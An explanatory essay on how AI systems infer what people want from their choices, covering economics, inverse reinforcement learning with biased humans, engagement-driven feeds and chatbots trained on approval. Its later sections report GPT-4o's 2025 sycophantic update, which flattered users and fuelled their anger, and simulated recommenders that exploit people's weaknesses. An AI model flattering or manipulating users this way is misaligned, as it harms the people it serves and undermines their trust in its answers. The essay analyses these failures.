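Economists found a similar problem without assuming that anyone was irrational. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin give a deliberately absurd example. A woman chooses cake over a painful death every time, but she would be happiest if someone imposed the death on her without offering a choice. Her choices could never reveal this, because any choice, even one between having options and having none, gives her a way to avoid death. Their point is that we have to rely on common sense to rule the example out. A smoker might likewise be happier in a town where nobody sold cigarettes but never move to one, because moving would mean admitting that she can't resist them.

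Kőszegi and Rabin are much more hopeful than this example suggests. They think economists can work out people's wants and mistakes together by starting with choices in which the wants are obvious. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads three times, and a woman can choose between two bets on the next flip. The first pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, worth $105 on average. The second pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, worth $102.50 on average. She takes the second, which is worse. After three tails she makes the opposite error, and when she has seen no flips she chooses well. She seems to believe the gambler's fallacy, that tails is due after a run of heads.

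Knowing that she expects tails after three heads helps to interpret a less obvious choice. Suppose that, after three heads, she is offered two bets. The first gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. The second gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If she chooses the first, she has given up a piece of fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of oranges, so she must like oranges better than apples. An economist who assumed that she understood coins could not have learned this. The inference depends on assuming that she wants money equally whichever way the coin lands, and doesn't just enjoy betting on a change. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) calls this kind of assumption "painfully reasonable".

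They also suggest using bets to study addiction. A smoker could win a small sum by correctly predicting whether she will accept a cigarette next week. If she keeps betting that she will refuse and keeps losing, she is wrong about her own future choices. Louis Giordano and colleagues found related evidence in 2002, when they asked long-term heroin addicts to put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who were not craving the drug offered significantly less than those who were, although they were all choosing for the same future situation. Even experienced addicts seem to underestimate a craving they don't currently feel. An AI could correct for that error, but it would still need to know whether an addict who feels a craving wants it satisfied.

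Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge people's welfare without a theory of their mistakes. They proposed that one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. This criterion follows her choices where they are consistent, but it cannot rank the options where they are not. It cannot rank cake and fruit for the woman in the canteen who takes whichever is in front, or smoking and not smoking for someone who accepts a cigarette at night and refuses one in the morning. To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to set aside suspect choices, such as those based on false information. But deciding which of the smoker's choices are suspect again requires a normative assumption.

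Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour contains too little information to reveal both what she wants and what she believes. If she has two possible actions in each of three situations, a formula from Rawat and Rust shows that 3 numbers describe her behaviour, while 22 are needed to describe her preferences, beliefs and patience. Economists fill the gap by assuming some of the numbers. In a study of professional tennis, researchers assumed that servers wanted only to win the game, which let them infer what the servers believed about where to aim. More often, economists assume that people's beliefs are accurate and infer what they want. They may also assume that they know the reward for one action in every situation. Even a perfect fit to past behaviour wouldn't prove that these assumptions are correct.

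Work from 2026 has made it clearer what an observer can learn under each assumption. In the model of *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), an observer can work out both how much someone values things and how her beliefs vary from how often she picks each option in every possible pair. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers people for whom attention takes effort. In its simplest case, an observer can learn some of their values even if they started with false beliefs unknown to the observer, but can learn only certain features of the rest.

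Whether choices reveal preferences can depend on small changes in the assumptions. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) studies people whose choices between lotteries vary because their preferences do. If all those preferences obey the standard theory of expected utility, the choices reveal exactly how the preferences are distributed. The same is true if the preferences all fit a well-known model of people who hate disappointment, but not if they can come from a broader family that includes that model.

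People's preferences are harder to infer while they are still learning what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that if an observer assumes only that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero as she learns, her behaviour reveals her favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the others. The observer can estimate her whole reward function with limited error under a stronger assumption, that she chooses better actions more often in a precise mathematical pattern. But she would have to know exactly how good every action was to follow that pattern perfectly, and real people don't know this.

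*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses another option, which is to learn the planner from cases where the reward function is already known. An AI could watch people play games for points, see how they go wrong, and use what it learned to interpret their other choices. This works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes with cigarettes as they do in games, and if the players were trying to score points.

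## Inferring wants by modelling people's mistakes

The impossibility proof doesn't rule out inferring what people want if the AI assumes something about how they choose. The usual assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better options more often than worse ones but make random errors. The probability that someone takes an action a is proportional to e^(β × Q(a)), where Q(a) is the reward she can expect, now and later, from taking that action, and e is about 2.718. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to never making a mistake.

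Suppose abstaining after dinner is worth 1 point more to the smoker than smoking. The formula then predicts that she abstains on 73% of evenings if β is 1 and 95% if β is 3. An AI watching her does the calculation in reverse. If she smokes on nine evenings out of ten, smoking is nine times as likely as abstaining, so at β = 1 the AI concludes that smoking is worth about 2.2 points (ln 9) more to her than abstaining.

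Changing β doesn't help. At β = 10 the AI would conclude that smoking is worth 0.22 points more, and at β = 0.1 that it is worth 22 points more, but it would always conclude that she prefers whatever she does more often. Random errors tend to cancel out over many evenings, but a craving pushes her the same way each time, so a longer record only makes the AI more certain of the wrong answer.

The assumption is still widely used. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as based on the best possible behaviour plus noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model for training AI systems on people's judgements, and says developers usually keep β fixed. It proposes varying β so that judgements that probably reflect a bias count for less. This could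 help when most of a person's judgements are sound. But a lower β would only make the AI give less weight to the smoker's cigarettes, not treat them as a sign that she wants to quit.

The formula also leaves open what people are comparing when they choose. Researchers who show people two clips of behaviour and ask which is better have usually assumed that people add up the reward within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer it. Knox and colleagues assumed instead that people prefer the clip that is closer to the best possible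 driving. In a test with real people, this assumption predicted their preferences better than the usual one.

### Alice and the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues added two kinds of mistake to the random errors: false beliefs and inconsistent impatience. Their simulated people walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. If she wanted doughnuts, she should have gone to a branch closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. An AI that allows only for random errors has to treat her route as a very unlikely accident.

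Evans and colleagues explain it by hyperbolic discounting. To a hyperbolic discounter, a reward that is d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures her impatience. If k is 1 and she can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow, the $100 is worth 100 to her and the $110 is worth 110/2, or 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 100/31, or 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or 3.44, so she would rather wait for the $110. But when the thirtieth day comes, she will change her mind. Someone who discounted by the same percentage every day would never do this, because the extra day's wait would reduce the value of the $110 by the same proportion however far away the payments were.

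The same arithmetic explains Alice's walk, with steps in place of days. Suppose doughnuts are worth 6 to her, and she starts five steps from the shop and seven from the café. At the start, the doughnuts are worth 6/6, or 1, and the café is worth an eighth of its full value, so she heads for the café if its full value is more than 8. At the shop door, the doughnuts are worth their full 6, while the café is still two steps away and worth a third of its full value, so she gives in unless that full value is more than 18. An observer who knew the other numbers and saw her head for the café but stop for doughnuts could conclude that the café is worth between 8 and 18 to her, which is more than the doughnuts.

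Alice is what Evans and colleagues call naive, because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts her own weakness, and she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. However, Beth might also have taken that route because she wanted to eat at a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. The AI therefore has to infer her wants, beliefs and biases together. It considers many complete explanations, each of which specifies what she wants, which places she thinks are open, whether she is naive or sophisticated, how impatient she is and how random her choices are. It then applies Bayes' rule:

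P(explanation given the walk) ∝ P(walk given the explanation) × P(explanation)

Suppose Beth would take this route 20% of the time if she were avoiding temptation, 30% of the time if she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, and 1% of the time by accident. If the three explanations were equally likely before the AI saw her take it, their probabilities are now 39%, 59% and 2%. If the AI then learns that she knew the shop was closed, the probability that she was avoiding temptation rises to 95%.

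Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain these walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew which places were open and had gone to the café twice before, and they rated temptation the best explanation. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds were also the three most probable under the model, and temptation came below false beliefs and ordinary preferences in both rankings. Temptation was less probable under the model because it explains the walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, like the one from 8 to 18.

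The third experiment was closest to the smoker's situation, because the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café only once. A model that doesn't account for impatience infers that she prefers doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. With so few people, 54% is indistinguishable from an even split.

Agreement with people is also a limited test. Alice isn't real, so nobody can check what she wants, and the experiments show at most that the model's interpretations of behaviour roughly match people's. Evans and colleagues wanted researchers to find a better standard. Their model also relies on the normative assumption that Alice really wants what she would choose if delay made no difference.

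### Learning the mistakes from data

Programmers can include only the biases they have thought of, and choosing the wrong one can have strange results. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late because she underestimated the work. An AI that tried to explain her behaviour as impatience might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

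Shah and colleagues tried to train a neural network to learn people's planners from their behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This wasn't enough to rule out explanations that reverse both the planner and the rewards, so one version also assumed that the AI already knew what the person wanted in some tasks. Another assumed that people are close to optimal, so the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted its planner and its estimate of the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

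The people in these tests were simulated too. They moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type had a version that also made random errors. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers worked out the best behaviour for it and measured how much of the available true reward that behaviour would collect. They also tested how well each method predicted people's moves in new grids.

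| Method | True reward collected, average over all simulated people | Moves predicted correctly, perfect planners only |
|---|---|---|
| Assume people are perfect planners | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn the planner with no starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

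Learning the planner was 7 to 10 points better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. But all five methods relied on a neural network that planned only approximately, which reduced the reward they collected. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, an exact calculation collected 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the methods that learned. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation lost more reward than learning the biases gained. However, exact calculation collected less than 10% for some of the simulated people who made random errors.

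In the last row of the table, the network had no starting point. It predicted people's moves best but learned almost nothing about their rewards, so an AI that predicts people well may not know what they want. Anyone choosing between these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked this one.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

An AI that understands how someone makes mistakes can learn more about what they want from their mistakes than it could from perfect choices. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved this for some simple cases, including choices between two actions. Suppose one smoker slightly prefers to abstain and another desperately wants to. If both were perfectly rational, both would abstain every evening. If they were instead Boltzmann-rational, meaning more likely to choose an option the more strongly they preferred it,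 the one who cared more would smoke less often, so the AI could tell them apart.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where the AI had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function, so the AI learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged, unless they cared a lot about speed; those who did drove off the road to overtake. Watching the three-step planners reduced the AI's uncertainty from four equally likely possibilities to the equivalent of two. The team also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small, randomly generated worlds. Seven of them could make people's rewards easier to infer, at least at some strengths and with enough data.

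Beth's detour is informative for the same reason. A smoker who walks the long way home to avoid the kiosk shows that she wants to quit. Someone with perfect self-control could walk straight past it, which would tell us much less about what they want.

But the AI has to know what kind of mistake people are making. When Chan and colleagues had it treat systematic biases as random errors, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its guesses before it had seen any behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby without noticing a large one further away, and the AI would infer that the large one wasn't worth much more to her. Knowing the kind of bias was often enough, even if the AI was wrong about how strong the bias was.

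These people were also simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that to test the AI on real people, the researchers would first have to find out what those people truly wanted, which would require making their own assumptions about people's biases.

### How much a wrong model costs

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error about what someone wants. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. However small the error in the model, there could be a person whose behaviour would lead the AI to infer a badly wrong reward function. But that person is contrived, because she departs from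 the model at exactly the actions the AI happened to record.

The encouraging result limits the average error:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the model and the person

The gap measures how much the model's probabilities for each action differ from the person's, and c is larger when her behaviour depends more sharply on what she wants. Halving the gap halves the limit on the error. The result requires her behaviour to respond to her wants in an orderly way. For instance, if she prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better must never cause her to switch to vanilla. A footballer would probably break this condition if she missed fewer penalties as she started to care about scoring, but more once she cared too much.

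Hong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated biases and on ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The AI inferred the pad's position more accurately as its model of the players became more realistic, and small errors in the model never made its inferences disastrously wrong. The game showed the players where to land, so the researchers knew what they were trying to do, which is rare with real people.

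Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the usual models tolerate. A model that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no error in that assumption. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about that and still find the best behaviour for a person if, in every situation, she takes the best action more often than any other. A smoker who would be better off abstaining but usually smokes doesn't meet this condition. None of the usual models tolerates a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future or how their actions affect the world.

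This result treated the AI's answer as either right or wrong, so it didn't show whether a slightly wrong discount rate would do much harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the errors and concluded that even very mild misspecification can cause very large ones.

Skalse and Abate also criticised Hong and colleagues for measuring error by how much the numbers in two reward functions differ. Suppose smoking is worth 0.01 to one woman and abstaining is worth 0, and the reverse is true for another woman. The numbers hardly differ, but the women want opposite things. Multiplying one woman's numbers by 10,000 would change the numbers a lot but not her preferences. Skalse and Abate's measure is zero exactly when two reward functions rank every policy in the same order. They add that Hong and colleagues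 never showed that their orderliness condition usually holds.

These criticisms are fair, so the encouraging result doesn't guarantee that an AI will get anyone's priorities right. But proving that mild errors can do great harm doesn't show that they usually do. The Lunar Lander experiment is some evidence that ordinary clumsiness is far from the worst case, though we can't infer much from it about addiction.

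### People who are still learning what they like

The models so far treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, but people often have to find out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, gives the example of a film service whose user tries several genres before discovering she enjoys thrillers most.

The paper's weaker assumption is that her average regret shrinks towards zero. For example, by not always watching her favourite genre, she might lose 10 points of enjoyment over her first 100 films and 100 points over her first 10,000. If no film is worth more than one point, a service that always recommends the genre she chose most recently will lose at most one point more in total than she does. But the service couldn't rank the other genres, because someone who only ever watches thrillers might hate comedies or like them just as much.

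The stronger assumption is that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimate of how much she likes each genre, and that these estimates approach the truth. The service can then estimate her rewards from how often she chooses each genre. If she has watched 60 thrillers and 30 comedies, and β is 1, the service infers that she values thrillers ln 2 (about 0.69) points more than comedies. Her early experiments distort the counts, but they make up a shrinking share of the total as she watches more. If she learns fast enough and keeps watching every genre, the service's average error approaches zero.

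For this to work, the service needs the correct value of β, and she needs to have a settled taste to discover. She also has to learn from experience. This may be a reasonable assumption for films, but the smoker has had years of experience and still buys a packet every day.

### Learning without an expert

Instead of using the Boltzmann formula, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, have someone give the AI an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The AI rules out every reward function under which anyone's shortfall would exceed that person's limit, so watching more people can only shorten the list of reward functions that remain.

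If the stated limits are correct, the true reward function always stays on the list. Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about the other reward functions. The first is that if the limits are tight and some mixture of the people's behaviour comes close to the ideal, the ideal behaviour is nearly the best under every reward function that remains. The second holds even if nobody comes close to the ideal, but it requires enough variety among the people that, for every seriously wrong reward function, someone's behaviour rules it out.

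The researchers tested the second case on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew about only one. They scored each reward function the AI inferred by how far the ideal behaviour fell short of the best possible behaviour under that function, so a perfect inference would score 0. Going from one person to 20 reduced the shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a standard method based on noisy rationality. The standard method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of these people ignored most of the shortcuts.

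The method also worked on a small language model that learned to judge answers to arithmetic problems from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools. After learning from all five, the model rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. With the standard method, it did so 32% of the time on average, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

This method would be harder to use for finding out what one person wants. Kim and colleagues assume that everyone the AI watches has the same goal, which is reasonable for people doing sums but not for smokers, some of whom want to quit while others don't. Someone also has to set limits on how far people's behaviour falls short of what is best for them. When nobody knows these limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up. Anyone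 can check the answers in arithmetic, but to set the limit for a smoker, someone would already have to decide how many of her cigarettes could be mistakes.

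## Feeds and chatbots trained on clicks and approval

Billions of people already use systems that learn what they want from what they do. The most familiar is the social media feed, which predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post and ranks the posts by those predictions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, explain that in April 2023 Twitter's feed predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's feed reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether she would like or comment on it.

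Suppose a feed gives a post 1 point for a like and 10 for a reply, and ranks posts by the points it expects them to get. A woman has a 30% chance of liking a photograph of her neighbour's baby and a 1% chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. She has only a 5% chance of liking a post that insults the party she votes for, but an 8% chance of replying, so it scores 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85. The feed puts the insult first, and if she sends an angry reply, it counts that as a sign that she wanted to see the post.

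A feed trained on clicks is built on the assumption that people want whatever they engage with. Where that assumption is wrong, the feed's model of what people want is misspecified, and training on more clicks won't correct it.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a platform with no greed, which only wanted its users to be happy, could give them a feed they regret using. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten all the potato chips and kindly refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had contained salad.

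In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, there is a probability p that the impulsive self is hooked, in which case she goes straight on to the next post. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each post until she has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that she still wants more. Each post also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. On average, she sees 1/(1 − q) posts before she has had enough and another p/(1 − p) because she is hooked, which gives two formulas:

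average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, her reflective self doesn't open the app. The table gives invented examples in which v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | p | q | Average session | Average benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hooks | 0 | 0.8 | 5 posts | 5 |
| Some hooks | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 posts | 4 |
| Many hooks | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 posts | 2 |
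| Too many hooks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 posts, because she quits | 0 |
| No hooks, but content that interests her for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 posts | 8 |

The platform can measure the length of her sessions but not how much she benefits from them. Adding many hooks and making the content more interesting look equally successful because both lengthen her average session from five posts to eight, but the hooks lower her benefit to 2 and the more interesting content raises it to 8. If the platform keeps adding hooks as long as her sessions get longer, it will stop when p is about 0.83, where her average session is ten posts and her benefit is zero. With slightly more hooks, she leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

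Removing every hook isn't always best for her either, because content that hooks people may also be better. If v rose with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, her benefit would peak at 6 when p was 0.5, compared with 5 if there were no hooks. But a platform that maximised the length of her sessions would raise p to about 0.9, where she would see nearly 14 posts and again gain nothing.

In the model, a person's real preferences are those of the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this is a normative assumption. It is easy to accept when the choice is whether to eat potato chips, but less obviously right when someone thinks she ought to read about economics and enjoys the football news.

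In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so how often someone comes back may show more about what she wants than how long she stays. Milli and colleagues note that researchers built a recommender on this idea in 2024. However, people also open apps out of habit, and then the number of visits would be misleading too.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's feed gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the feed would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each person questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

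People liked the tweets the feed chose slightly more than the most recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the most recent political tweets (by 0.18). The tweets it chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile to the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this feed than with one that showed the latest tweets, so they seem to have spent more time on a selection of political tweets that they liked less.

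The researchers then took each person's roughly 20 tweets and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the feed. It was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other party. It filtered out insults to the person's own party but included about as much hostility towards the other party as the feed did.

So asking people what they want to see may give them more of what they already agree with. It isn't clear that this happens outside politics. Amanda Agan and colleagues found that on Facebook, ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. They also point out that the pool held only 20 tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so it may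 have contained few polite tweets from political opponents. Their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

The audit measured people's reactions to single tweets, so it couldn't show whether a feed changes people over time. Field experiments that change people's feeds for weeks have had mixed results. Milli and colleagues describe a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political sides over up to three months. A more recent randomised trial on X, formerly Twitter, did find a change in people's politics, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*. In that article, the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán said the trial shows that people's political priorities can change while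 their party identity stays the same.

If that is right, a feed can change some of the wants it is supposed to learn. Hibbard worried about an AI that would deliberately make people easier to satisfy. A feed can change people's wants without any such plan, because it learns from each day's clicks, and some of those clicks result from what it showed people the day before.

### Habits people would rather not have

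Researchers can find out how much of people's social media use is habit by interrupting it. In a 2020 experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, Facebook users who were paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks reported greater well-being. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) reports that they used Facebook 22% less afterwards than before, and takes this as a sign that part of their earlier use was habitual. But the participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. They also went back to most of their old use, either because they valued it or because the habit had survived the break.

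Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure the problem more directly in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid people to use social media less for a while, and found that people still used it less after the payments ended, as you would expect if social media were habit-forming. They also let people set limits on their own future screen time, and these limits substantially reduced use. People without self-control problems would have little reason to restrict themselves this way. Using an economic model based on these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. On that estimate, a feed that treated all use as wanted would be wrong about nearly a third of it, and could not identify which third.

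Morewedge and colleagues argue that this is a general flaw in algorithms that learn from behaviour. Such algorithms pick up habits, such as smoking, that people no longer endorse or never did. Morewedge and colleagues also give the example of Netflix users, who tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that the service recommends. The algorithm learns from what people choose in the moment, when the immediately rewarding option is most attractive, and not from what they want when they are planning their week or looking back on it.

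An algorithm can also mistake the effect of circumstances for a preference. People save more for retirement if the money comes out of future pay rises than out of their present income. An algorithm that had seen only one of these arrangements would infer that people like saving or that they don't, depending on which one it had seen.

Morewedge and colleagues don't want designers to replace behavioural data with surveys, because people often can't explain their own preferences. They suggest combining the two and watching people over longer periods. In *Like It or Not*, the philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026) make the more basic objection that the usual justification for recommenders is incoherent. Developers usually say that the systems estimate people's preferences and can therefore recommend things that are good for them.

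### A recommender that knows people's weaknesses

One response is to give the AI a better model of people's mistakes, as Evans and colleagues did for Alice and the doughnut shop. But an AI that knows Alice gives in at the shop door could use that knowledge to steer her past the shop or open another one on her route. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a video recommender to see how much this matters, in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*.

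Each day the recommender chooses one of 1,000 new videos for a user, and its only aim is to get her to watch to the end. Five numbers describe how much she likes things such as particular genres and storylines, and five more describe how susceptible she is to tricks such as cliffhangers. Each video has ten matching numbers. If D is the distance between the video and her preferences, and d is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses, the probability that she finishes it is e^(−D² − d²). Watching is worth 10 − 100D² to her, which depends only on how well the video matches her preferences, and doing something else is worth 0.

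Say one video suits her tastes well (D² = 0.05) but uses tricks that don't work on her (d² = 0.5). She would finish it 58% of the time, and it is worth 5 to her. Another suits her tastes less well (D² = 0.15) but uses tricks that work very well on her (d² = 0.05). The recommender picks the second video because she would finish it 82% of the time, even though it is worth −5 to her and she would be better off turning off the screen.

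Gorman and Armstrong found that a recommender with full information about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off, with an average reward of around −2.4. One that chose whatever best fitted their preferences got them to finish only 46%, but their average reward was around +3. Gorman and Armstrong also tried a recommender that started with information only about people's preferences. It did the least harm at first, then more as it learned their weaknesses. Another started with information only about those weaknesses and exploited them as much as it could, then did less harm as it learned what people liked.

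Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI that knows people's irrationalities is more dangerous than one that knows their values, and that teaching it values directly would be better than having it learn people's biases and infer their values from there. The conclusion depends partly on the simulation's assumption that a successful trick is worth nothing to the user. The head start also didn't last, because all the recommenders that aimed at finished videos gradually came to behave like the one that had full information.

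The recommender's objective had a larger and more lasting effect than the information it started with. The most harmful recommenders eventually learned people's preferences. The one that benefited people had this information too, but used it to choose videos they would value. This fits Muehlhauser's reply to Hibbard that capability does not imply motivation.

A system that maximises clicks can do the opposite of what people want, even without exploiting anyone. Gorman and Armstrong describe an experiment on a real website in which people clicked more when they had trouble finding what they wanted. A system rewarded for clicks would have made the site harder to use.

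### The flattering version of ChatGPT

Chatbots learn more from approval than from clicks. In the last stage of training, a developer has the model write responses to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

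In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, after adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI initially said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. It said the new signal based on these ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the problem they caused.

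The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that the company had put too much weight on immediate approval. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said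 it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

This was a mild version of what Yudkowsky had predicted for Hibbard's machine, which he thought might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces instead of making people happy. A thumbs-up, like a smile, is only a sign that things are going well for someone. Training made GPT-4o more likely to write whatever people had rewarded, and this didn't require it to plan anything or know that it was flattering anyone. If the smoker told it she was too stressed to quit this month and would start in the new year, she might give a thumbs-up to a reply that praised her for knowing her limits, but not to one that reminded her she had said the same thing last year.

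The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the new training signal. If people approve of flattery when they receive it, a flattering model will look good in both training and testing. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the results from users look good.

Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond one update. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that sycophantic chatbots make people more certain and more extreme in their views without their noticing. People who discussed a personal conflict with such a chatbot also became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. A large analysis of real conversations found that users can rate exchanges more highly when the chatbot makes a personal judgement for them, for example by dictating exactly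 what to write in a sensitive message.

### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

Cheng and colleagues studied how often people use chatbots as oracles, that is, ask them for a judgement or decision on a subjective personal question. A user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is doing this, but one who asks what might make the criticism fair or unfair is not. The researchers used a language model to classify about 69,000 public prompts and 140,834 messages from 52 Americans who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, some going back to December 2022.

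When a given donor asked a personal question, the odds that they were asking for a verdict or decision rose by about 40% a year. These requests did not grow significantly as a share of everything donors typed, partly because donors asked the chatbot to write personal messages less often.

The donors did not know their own habits well. Before seeing an analysis of their histories, they ranked the ways they used chatbots, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. In 49% of cases where asking for a verdict was among a person's three most common uses, the person left it out or ranked it near the bottom. For other uses, the figure was 19%. Afterwards, 92% agreed that the analysis was accurate, although some of the mismatch may have arisen because the donors interpreted the categories differently from how the classifier applied them. This is a small but direct example of a machine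 using people's records to detect habits they had not noticed themselves.

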